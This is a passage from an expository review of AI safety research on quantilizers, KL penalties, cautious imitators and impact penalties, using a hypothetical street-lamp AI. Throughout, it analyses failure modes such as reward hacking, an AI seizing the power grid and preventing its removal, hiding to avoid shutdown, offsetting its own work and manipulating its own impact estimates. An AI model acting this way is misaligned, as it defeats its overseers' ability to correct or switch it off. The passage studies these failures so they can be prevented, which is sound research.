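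A small *q* would not solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a system that picks at random among answers above a reward threshold, which is how a quantilizer works apart from ties. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the true value falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Very high rewards are then due to large errors and have almost no relation to quality. The result is no worse than with no optimisation, but the analysis assumes that large errors do no harm of their own.

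Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They examined two open reward models and found that most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text to which one of the models would wrongly give a high reward. Producing the best example 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

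Kwa and colleagues don't treat this as proof that current training works because of the penalty. They could not search all possible text, and errors in practice seem to depend on the true value, so their favourable theorem may not apply. A designer can rule out heavy tails by putting an upper limit on the reward, such as the lamp's maximum score of 1. That suits a lamp, but a stock-trading system with such a limit would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses.

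### Imitators that are unsure what people would do

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a problem that remains even with a limited reward. Developers want the system to act much as trusted people would, but they can only keep it close to a model that predicts those people's actions. In situations it has never seen, a good predictor can't rule out every action that the people would never take, so it gives some of these actions some probability. The system can then choose them without moving far from the predictor.

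The proof concerns an ideal predictor that combines every computable explanation of the data, giving shorter ones more weight. Suppose one explanation describes how the engineers run the lamp. Another describes the same behaviour until the first solar eclipse over the corner, then has the engineers maximise the lighting regardless of the consequences. Both fit the data equally well until the eclipse, so if the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight. A system that waits for the eclipse can therefore start to maximise with a KL divergence of at most about 14 nats, even though no real engineer would behave that way.

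More data helps little, because the system can wait for any event that has not yet occurred and is simple to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. They trained the teacher further, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of up to 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from starting the silence, because the original model readily continued it. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent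 less consistently. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat teacher's about 89 per cent of the time.

A quantilizer with *q* = 1/22,026 would use a budget of 10 nats. That is enough for the lamp system to seize the grid every time, which takes only 9.2 nats, the logarithm of 10,000. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token. An allowance of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 25.6 nats over 256 tokens, enough to make a one-in-100-billion sequence certain.

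The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a trained system can find a simple habit that the base model would rarely start but would readily continue. However, Mixtral is not an ideal predictor, and a teacher staying silent is not a catastrophe. The experiment also did not test the claim, on which the proof relies, that plans with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe.

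Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible. If one of these explanations gives engineers zero probability of seizing the grid after an eclipse, so does the imitator. When the explanations differ, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and it uses the remainder to ask a person for help. A suitable setting makes it very likely that the true explanation is among the plausible ones. If it is, a policy that stays within a given KL divergence of this imitator also stays within that divergence of the people themselves.

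Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. It would also need people available to answer its requests for help, although the chance that it makes one tends to zero over time. Like a quantilizer, it would achieve less than a superhuman planner could, because it excludes both good and bad plans that people would never choose.

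## Penalising difference from a baseline world

An impact penalty lowers each plan's score according to how much the plan would change the world, rather than excluding plans that people would never choose. The engineer's resource penalty counted only what the system used. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) tried to penalise the change itself. They wanted a definition of low impact general enough to make even a carelessly specified goal safe. A powerful AI with the goal of making paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone.

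Their system maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the score for the task, R is the plan's impact, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters compared with the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the system can easily get close to. Without a limit, a large enough gain in u could outweigh any impact. If the lamp's score counted correctly lit hours on every street corner the system could reach, then with μ = 1, a plan with an impact of 1,000 would be worthwhile if it added more than 1,000 hours. The share of hours on target can't exceed 1, and an unlit lamp already scores 0.01, so no plan can gain more than 0.99. If doing nothing has zero impact, the system will never choose a plan with an impact above 0.99/μ.

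### The world in which the system stayed off

Measuring a plan's impact requires a baseline to compare its results with. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which the AI never turned on. The signal that starts their AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it doesn't. Because both events are possible, the AI can estimate how likely any future is under each and compare the two probabilities.

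The designers would also keep the AI in a sealed box so that people outside could not tell whether it was running. Otherwise, their reactions to its mere existence would count as part of its impact. If the signal were blocked, the designers would probably notice and try again, so the paper refers to separate methods for making the system exclude later attempts from its comparison.

A harder problem is that every act changes almost everything a little. A lit lamp warms the air, which changes how the air moves and eventually changes the weather in another country. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They still class the breakfast as low-impact, because any number of small events could have swung the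 election. Knowing about the apricots would not have changed a forecaster's prediction, but knowing that the AI had forged ballots would have.

Suppose chaotic effects count, and the disturbance to the weather gives every plan except leaving the lamp unlit an impact of 1,000. Then no weight makes the system simply light the lamp. At any weight above about 0.00099, it does nothing. At lower weights, it removes the sun, because equal penalties leave the order of the other four plans unchanged.

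Arbital describes two more ways in which chaos could lead a system astray. The system might steer a hurricane to a useful place, since its actions will rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway. It might also build a machine to control the weather and stop its later actions from disturbing it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the problem is worse for more capable systems, because a system that predicts well can trace more of the remote consequences of an ordinary act. Making it predict less well would not help, since it needs good predictions to avoid side effects.

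Comparing probabilities avoids much of this, but Arbital raises the concern that a system that ignores unforeseeable effects could release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. This concern is weaker if the comparison includes the total number of people poisoned, which the system may be able to predict without knowing who they are. Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that compared probabilities in this way when they wrote. Existing methods compared what actually happened with one particular alternative.

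### Ways to measure the difference

Armstrong and Levinstein propose several measures. One describes the world by a very long list of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect that the list would need millions or even billions of entries. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on every entry. If V stands for one combination of values, the impact is

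R = the maximum over all V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Nobody has to care about Io's rotation or measure it, because the system only estimates how its plan would change the probabilities. The hope is that a system could not gain great power without disturbing something on such a varied list. The list has to leave out facts tied directly to the system being on, such as its own electricity use, but it can include a whole county's electricity use if the system's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. A system that already controlled the world could set every entry to its expected value, so the measure has to stop it before it gains that control.

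The maximum in this formula works poorly for a long list. Suppose a million combinations are equally likely if the system stays off, and removing the sun makes a completely different million equally likely. The probability of any one combination then changes by at most one in a million. Adding up the differences over all combinations would detect the change, and the paper allows for softer versions of the formula. However, both the largest difference and the sum have a fixed upper limit, so once a plan has changed everything on the list, further damage adds nothing to the penalty.

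Impact can also depend on how much it matters to know that the system ran. This measure takes a large set of objectives u′, such as a farmer's harvest, a shop's takings and a collector's catch of moths. For each one, it compares the expected score if the system ran with the expected score if it did not, given the same other facts S:

R = the maximum over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

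Lighting the lamp slightly changes the expected number of moths and does not affect the harvest, while removing the sun drastically changes both. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could choose objectives that together represent roughly everything people may care about, with others added as a safeguard. The designer would still have to put these objectives on a common scale, because the formula does not specify how to compare ten moths with ten tonnes of wheat.

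A third proposal treats an undetectable change as a small one. If a nineteenth-century Londoner left no trace, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal observer who looks at a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years on, and receives a growing random sample of the facts about it. They measure the share of facts the observer needs before the evidence is expected to favour either "the AI ran" or "it did not" by more than ten to one. A system that has transformed the world leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample is enough. The paper sets the penalty R equal to this share, which would penalise inconspicuous systems most, so a working version would have to reverse the scale.

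Comparing the two worlds at only one date also fails to penalise any impact that the system undoes before then. A commenter on *reduced impact ai no back channels* pointed out that an advanced system could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting things back. A lamp could control the city's grid for decades, then return it and destroy the records. Comparing the worlds at many dates would make this harder.

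The most abstract proposal compares only the general shape of the two probability distributions. Without a powerful AI, the future might turn out in many ways, whereas an unrestrained AI might concentrate it on the few outcomes that score best, changing the average, the spread and the peaks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers use to keep language models close to their starting point, does not work here because the AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other, which makes the divergence infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking among measures of divergence that have an upper limit, but acknowledge that a system might produce a future that looks similar in these formal respects and is still tightly optimised for its task.

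All of these measures rely on the system's own predictions. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that a system could lower its penalty by altering its model of the world until its plans appeared to have little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly worry that a system could modify the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They were not fully reassured by the argument that a system committed to low impact should aim to keep its estimates accurate.

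### Choosing the weight

The following table lists invented impacts for the five lamp plans. The third column is the ratio of extra gain to extra impact. The system takes a step only if this ratio is higher than μ, so μ is the smallest gain it will accept for one more unit of impact.

| Plan | Impact R | Added score / added impact | Weights at which the system chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp never lit | 0 | | above 49 |
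| Lamp lit at night | 0.01 | 0.49 / 0.01 = 49 | 12 to 49 |
| Lamp plus a daytime shade | 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.04 = 12 | about 0.00038 to 12 |
| The same, plus seizing the power grid and preventing removal | 50 | 0.019 / 49.95 = about 0.00038 | about 0.00000095 to 0.00038 |
| Removing the sun | 1,000 | 0.0009 / 950 = about 0.00000095 | below about 0.00000095 |

With any weight between 0.00038 and 49, the system chooses one of the two mild plans that light the corner. The top of this range is more than 100,000 times the bottom, so a designer with these numbers could easily choose a weight within it. The range is so wide only because the seizure has a thousand times the impact of the shade. If a faulty measure gave the seizure an impact of 0.051, barely above the shade's 0.05, the system would not choose the shade at any weight. As the weight fell below about 12.2, the system would switch directly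 from lighting the lamp at night to seizing the grid.

A designer who doesn't know the impacts has to find the weight by trial. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer might lower the weight a million times without effect, then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one on the next step. This could happen even with the wide range in the table. A designer who starts at 1,000 and subtracts 50 each time will see an unlit lamp at every weight down to 50, and then reach zero, where the system removes the sun.

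Dividing the weight by two each time would avoid that jump here, but steps of any size can skip a safe range that is narrow enough. The designer may also fail to notice when the system has left the safe range. Naiff and Goel point out that the system may foresee long-term effects that its designers do not.

In some cases there may be no safe range, which Armstrong and Levinstein regard as the central failure of tuning. People who see that an advanced AI has done something may report and discuss it, and the news might affect economic policy, philosophy or the development of later AI. The first street lamp run by a superhuman system might be famous, even though a city would hardly notice another lamp. If the system can predict that any visible action will have such effects, it must either do nothing or have a large impact.

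*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a milder version of the trade-off in an experiment where language-model agents could grant one another favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also lowered the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the agents that asked for help succeeded less often by the same amount. The penalty covered one named harm instead of impact in general, but it still discouraged some useful help.

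*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The designer no longer has to guess one number for every situation, but somebody still has to define a violation. Limiting the rate of violations also protects people only if they can recover from the few that occur, as a city could from an unwanted shade but not from the loss of the sun.

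### What to compare the world with

Later researchers have tried other baselines. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that a baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. A baseline can be a bad state of affairs, as long as the system did not cause it.

Using the world as it was when the system started as the baseline works only if nothing else changes, because the system is also penalised for changes it did not cause. Suppose someone switches the lamp on at noon. By evening the sky has darkened, so the penalty has risen although the lamp has done nothing. Unlike the original lamp, which had a reason to remove the sun, this one could reduce its penalty by stopping the sunset if it were powerful enough. It would have the same reason to prevent other changes, such as children growing and shops selling their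 stock.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call this behaviour *interference* and produced it in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person, and the system earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. One of two equally quick routes to the square knocks the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, the system usually left the sushi alone. When the baseline was the starting state, penalties for lost options made the system remove the sushi to stop the person from eating it, which would be irreversible.

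A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), gives an exact test for interference. The test removes the reward for the task and keeps only the part of the score meant to prevent side effects. The system has an incentive to interfere if it could then score higher than by following the default course, such as doing nothing. The lamp with the noon baseline fails this test because, even with no corner to light, it would score higher by stopping the sunset.

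Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline avoids the problem, because the sun also sets in the world where the lamp stayed off. Its weakness is *offsetting*, in which a system undoes its own work to return to the baseline. In another of the 2018 simulations, the system earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an intact vase was a difference from the baseline. The system took the vase off the belt, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. Five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline led to offsetting, and a sixth sometimes did.

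Arbital's example of offsetting is an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual number of deaths constant by other means. The lamp might do something similar. Suppose its light lets a cyclist avoid a kerb they would otherwise have hit, breaking an arm. The unbroken arm is a difference from the baseline, so the penalty would be lower if the arm were broken some other way. Offsetting can do more harm as time passes because, as Naiff and Goel note, people make decisions that rely on the change. For example, if traders have opened a night market under the lamp, switching it off is worse than never having lit it.

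The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares the result of each action with what would happen if the system did nothing at that moment. Everything the system has already done becomes part of the baseline, so the system gains nothing by undoing its earlier actions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline because it penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison for software agents. An action counts as having a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes something on an agreed list, such as financial ledgers, databases or security permissions, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself.

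In the 2018 simulations, this baseline prevented both interference and offsetting. The tests were tiny, the system had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and the researchers chose the best of eight weights for each penalty. The results therefore show what each baseline encourages, but they are little evidence of how a system would behave on real streets.

The same feature that prevents offsetting can leave a system with no reason to prevent delayed harm from its own actions. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The penalty for opening the door includes the broken vase, and the agent receives that penalty whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close it.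 Similarly, a lamp system that digs a hole in the pavement for the posts of its shade would have no reason to cover the hole, because it would also stay open if the system did nothing.

Delayed harm causes a related problem. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next moment, and by the time it hits the ground, its destruction is part of the baseline. Designers can deal with this by comparing two simulated futures, one after the action and one after doing nothing, in which the system then stays idle. Lindner and colleagues object that this makes some safe actions look dangerous. In the simulation, a system that jumps can't prepare for its landing, because it never acts again. A crane lifting a panel of the shade would appear to leave it hanging until something broke.

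Doing nothing can also be harmful. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash, so a stepwise penalty would not discourage it from spilling the passenger's coffee, which would have spilled in the crash anyway. If the lamp already controlled the grid, doing nothing might cause a blackout, and any damage no worse than the blackout would go unpenalised. Using the world where the system never acted as the baseline does not always help, because a driver might hand over a car that is already moving. Lindner and colleagues therefore want the baseline to be a safe course of action, but consider it an open problem to find one for tasks that need continuous control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a related proposal by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy to judge a system's performance against an agent that hands every decision to a human.

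Krakovna's group favoured comparing each step with inaction in its 2018 paper, but its 2020 paper recommends running the default course from the beginning, so that the agent has a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper proves that, in environments without chance events, its method creates no incentive to interfere. It does not settle how to choose the default course.

Running the default from the beginning brings offsetting back. Lindner and colleagues discuss rewarding the system for every moment the task remains complete, so that it won't undo its work. A large enough reward might also make it ignore the side effects of keeping the task complete, and would give it a reason to resist being switched off. The lamp is already scored hour by hour, so it has a reason to stay lit, but it may still offset a consequence such as the cyclist's unbroken arm. Lindner and colleagues would rather separate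 the consequences of completing the task, which the system should leave alone, from those of the steps towards it, which it should clean up. For tasks with a clear end state, they suggest using a diagram of causes and effects to tell the two apart.

Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which a system plans for a limited period, compares its plan with doing nothing for that whole period, and then starts again from the new state. With a period of one day, the lamp system would have to cover its hole by evening but would have no reason to undo something it did last year. Harm that appears after the period ends would still not be penalised.

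### Size without human values

The designers of a measure also have to decide which changes count as large. Naiff and Goel discuss an example from Armstrong, which they call the *orbit imbalance problem*. An AI works out that its actions have very slightly shifted the Earth's balance, which will noticeably change the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth is a trivial change by comparison. The AI might even kill them if that helped it correct the orbits.

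Arbital considers a measure of this kind, which adds up how far every atom would move compared with doing nothing. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and all the people on it together weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms. If the measure multiplies mass by distance, shifting the Earth by one millimetre counts about 12,000 times as much as moving the human population 1,000 kilometres. The result is the same wherever those people end up and whether or not they survive the move.

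A physical measure would correctly assign a high impact to removing the sun, since that moves an enormous mass. It would fail for seizing the grid, because breaking into the control room from a computer moves hardly anything. A canopy over a street corner might weigh two tonnes, so adding the seizure to the shade would barely increase the measured impact, as with the faulty measure under which the seizure scored 0.051.

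Lindner and colleagues show the same fault in a chemical plant run by an AI, where the penalty depends on the mass of waste released. The AI chooses the reaction that gives high production with little waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one still lets the AI choose the toxic reaction.

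A useful measure therefore has to include some human values, but Naiff and Goel argue that it may need far fewer than a full account of what is good. People with opposite values often agree about whether an act is momentous. When they disagree, a cautious designer can count an act as high-impact if anyone would. The measure also needs to be accurate only for small changes, as long as it rates large ones as too large. Naiff and Goel suggest training a model on people's ratings of impact, but expect that a system might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

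Designers who know which actions they want to prevent can penalise them directly. In *RLVP* (2026), an agent trained with a penalty on specific actions that a program can verify took one-sixth as many destructive actions as an agent trained only on results, and issued more productive commands. *RLVP* recommends penalising concrete actions, never a lack of progress, and pairing each penalty with a reward for the acceptable alternative. Like an extra limit in an aspiration set, such a penalty covers only the harms that somebody has listed.

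### Large effects that people want

A penalty on impact also discourages large benefits. Floodlighting a district to find a missing child may be proportionate, but a system with a heavy penalty would leave the district dark. Armstrong and Levinstein propose several ways to permit a chosen effect while penalising other effects.

The simplest approach is to exclude the AI's message to its operators from the measured impact. A separate device sends a random message when the AI is off, so that any message could occur in either world. The measure then compares the two worlds given the same message. This discourages the system from influencing the world by any other route, but does not make the message itself safe.

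Designers can also make the comparison depend on success. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a device picks one at random if the AI is off. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The measure compares a world in which the AI ran and the owners announced success with a world in which it stayed off and they announced success. The random pick succeeds one time in a thousand, so the second world is lucky but otherwise ordinary, and the AI has to keep its own world similar to it. The AI therefore makes a result that could have happened by chance much more likely.

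One proposal divides a large effect between two systems. Armstrong first described it in *high impact from low impact*, and the later paper names the systems Alice and Bob. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and people can deflect it with a laser if they know where to aim. A single low-impact system would not help, because saving the Earth would have an enormous impact. So Alice supplies only the horizontal coordinate, and her objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the vertical coordinate is wrong and the laser will miss, so giving the right horizontal coordinate changes almost nothing. Bob supplies the vertical coordinate, and his objective counts only worlds in which Alice is off. Both systems are in fact on, so both coordinates are correct and the laser hits the asteroid.

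Suppose each coordinate has 10,000 possible values, and a random value replaces the answer of a system that is off. If Bob is off, Alice's correct answer raises the chance of a hit from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. The penalty counts only this small change as Alice's impact, although the real effect is to save the planet. Anything else Alice might do, such as escaping and taking over the world, would have a large impact whether Bob was off or not, so the penalty still discourages it.

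Commenters on Armstrong's post wondered whether an intelligent system would see through the trick. Armstrong replied that the systems need not hold false beliefs, because designers might get them to act *as if* something were true. A critic answered that designers who could do that would not need two coordinates. Armstrong kept them because "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define, while low impact and an assumed falsehood are each easier to define.

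Another commenter worried that a system that assumes the asteroid will strike might ignore any harm due to appear afterwards. It could run a fraudulent investment scheme to buy computers, as long as it chose victims who would not ask for their money before the impact. Kosoy posted a different objection under *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe system that only does mathematics could solve the problem. But if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, a "correct" coordinate might affect the world in a way nobody intended.

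In *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong identified a critical flaw. Alice could build a robot that supplies the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her objective ignores the worlds where Bob is on, so it does not penalise anything the robot does there. Armstrong tentatively proposed accepting Alice's output only if a superintelligent observer could not tell from it that Bob's state mattered. A robot that does not use Bob's state should behave as safely when he is on as when he is off.

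The design also fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other. Each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined. They considered having each robot learn a general idea of low impact from the worlds where the other is off and apply it everywhere. But the rule "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" also fits those worlds. People find this rule artificial, but nobody has found an easy way to exclude all such rules. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* continues the attempt with a laser that reduces the odds of a strike by a factor of about ten, and with AIs that design the goals of robots instead of supplying coordinates.

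### Small impacts that add up

The laser is designed to combine two small impacts into a large one, but impacts can also combine this way by accident. Suppose 10,000 corners each have their own system with a weight of 1. Each system puts up a shade with an impact of 0.05, and if the impacts add up, the total is 500, ten times the impact of seizing the grid. A single system in charge of all 10,000 corners, scored on the average share of hours on target, would do nothing, because even lighting every lamp at night would have an impact of 100 and could raise the score by only 0.49. The same penalty therefore results in a shade at every corner or in unlit lamps, depending on how the designers divide the work.

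According to Arbital, Armstrong noticed that two systems can also hide each other's impact when each is the other's backup. Suppose two controllers run one lamp, and each expects the other to seize the grid if it doesn't do so itself. Each then calculates that the city will lose control of its electricity whether or not it acts, so it counts its own impact as close to zero and seizes the grid. Under the same penalty rule, if each expected the other to stop at the shade, seizing the grid would count as having its full impact, and neither would do it.

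Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. They describe this as a patch for one problem. They would prefer a proof that no other problems remain, because people stop patching an idea when they can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe, which may be long before it is safe.

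## Penalising changes in what can still be achieved

Some penalties measure how much a plan changes what can still happen in the world, rather than how much it changes the way the world looks. Suppose a robot pushes a box two squares across an open floor. It can walk round the box and push it back. If it pushes the box two squares into a corner, nobody can get behind it again. Both pushes move the box the same distance, but after the second it can no longer be moved anywhere else.

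### What the system can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, define the *reachability* of a state y from a state x by the number of steps N that the system needs to get from one to the other:

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the system can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, distance no longer matters, and reachability is the chance of ever reaching the state.

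The simplest penalty of this kind is 1 − reach(current state, baseline state), which rises as it gets harder to return to the baseline. A single irreversible act can bring it to its maximum, so breaking one vase can add as much as breaking a hundred. This flaw matters most when the task itself requires an irreversible act. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that it could then set the kitchen on fire without further penalty.

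*Relative reachability* looks at all states, not only the baseline:

penalty = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

Suppose a room holds three vases, each whole or broken, which gives eight possible states. With γ = 1 and all the vases whole, a robot that can break vases but not mend them can still reach all eight. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is whole, and the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it loses access to seven states, and the penalty is 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but only weakly. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds slightly less than that in total. This is partly because the average gives every state the same weight. Krakovna's group suggests learning weights from people, who care about some states much more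 than others.

The 2020 paper turns the penalty into a bonus. Its reasoning is that side effects matter because people may want the system to do another job in the same place afterwards. A robot that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. The system does not know what the next job will be, so it treats every state as an equally likely goal. In simplified form, it receives

bonus = β × average over possible future tasks of γᴺ

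where N is now the number of steps that the future task would take, and β is the weight of future tasks against the present one. To remove the incentive to interfere with other people, the method also imagines a second system that has followed the default course and replaces N with the larger of the two systems' step counts. The real system then gains nothing by keeping a future task possible that would have become impossible anyway. In a world without chance events, this *future-task* method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

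### What the system could achieve

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) extends the idea from states to goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will often write the wrong objective, notice the mistake and correct it. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct objective before anyone has written it down.

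This is possible only if actions that affect the ability to pursue one goal tend to affect the ability to pursue others. For example, damaging a machine hinders every goal that involves it, and spilling paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. If this is generally true, a system that preserves its ability to pursue some other goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues call these other goals *auxiliary* and drew them at random in their trials.

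For each auxiliary goal *i*, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future score, with later gains discounted, that the system could get on that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. The system never actually switches to goal *i*. It only estimates how well it would do. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

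adjusted score = task score − λ × penalty / scale

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty the same whether a designer scores the auxiliary goals out of 10 or out of 1,000. The weight λ has the same role as Armstrong and Levinstein's μ. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

Relative reachability is roughly a special case of AUP, with one auxiliary goal per state and a penalty for losses only. It is much harder to calculate because it requires the reachability of every state from every other, and a world with a million states has about a trillion such pairs. AUP requires one set of estimates per auxiliary goal, and the designer chooses how many goals to include.

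We can apply AUP to the lamp by treating each of the five plans as a single action. In this example, the auxiliary goals are to keep the city's flower beds in bloom and its fountains running. If the system does nothing now, it could later maintain ten of each with its present budget and equipment. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| Plan | Flower beds it could keep in bloom | Fountains it could keep running | Penalty / scale |
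|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp never lit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lamp lit at night | 9.9 | 10 | 0.005 |
| Lamp plus a daytime shade | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.035 |
| The same, plus seizing the power grid and preventing removal | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Removing the sun | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shade uses some of the budget and puts part of one bed in the dark, so the penalty is (0.5 + 0.2) / 20 = 0.035. With the whole grid, the system could heat greenhouses and drive pumps all over the city, so the penalty is (30 + 30) / 20 = 3. Without the sun, the beds die and the fountains freeze, so the penalty is (10 + 10) / 20 = 1.

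Seizing power therefore has the highest penalty, three times that of ending life on Earth. The formula produces this order because the system's abilities can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. The scaled penalty for losses is never more than 1, however much a plan destroys.

With these numbers, the system builds the shade at any weight between about 0.021 and 16. Below 0.021 it removes the sun. It doesn't seize the grid at any weight, because removing the sun both scores higher on the task and has a lower penalty. A designer who slowly lowered the weight would therefore not see the system seize the grid as a warning before it removed the sun. But the table understates the penalty for removing the sun by treating the plan as one action. To remove a star, a system would first have to acquire enormous means, which would also help it with flower beds and fountains, so the penalty would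 apply to the preparations as well.

AUP barely penalises a system for putting a lit box over the light sensor. If the box leaves the system able to tend ten beds and run 9.99 fountains, the penalty is 0.0005, and a system scored on the sensor's reading would still choose the box. This is less of a failure than it looks, because Turner and colleagues want mistakes in the objective to stay correctable, and the city can remove the box and rewrite the objective.

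### Why gains count

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so a system is penalised even for becoming more able to grow flowers. Turner and colleagues explain this choice with the example of a system that expects its operators to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so its attainable scores are close to zero. Hiding in the factory would preserve its abilities, which is a gain on nearly every goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would therefore not discourage it from hiding.

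In the street-lamp example, the penalty must also count gains in what the system can achieve. If it counted only losses, seizing the grid would have a penalty of 0, while the shade would still have a penalty of 0.035. The system would then prefer seizing the grid, whatever weight the penalty was given.

Counting gains also discourages some useful work. Suppose the system could clear a blocked pipe on its way to the lamp, raising the number of fountains it could run from 10 to 12. The penalty would be 2 / 20 = 0.1, nearly three times the penalty for the shade. Krakovna's group makes the same point more generally in its 2018 paper, saying that penalising all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalising only losses does.

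### Trials on small boards

The early tests of these methods, from 2018 to 2020, used *gridworlds*, simulated boards of a few squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. The boards are small enough for a researcher to see exactly why an agent failed.

In the test that best separates the measures, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every move. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. In the 2018 trials, the simple penalty on leaving the baseline was therefore at its maximum on both routes, and it failed with every choice of baseline. Relative reachability and AUP both made the agent take the longer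 route.

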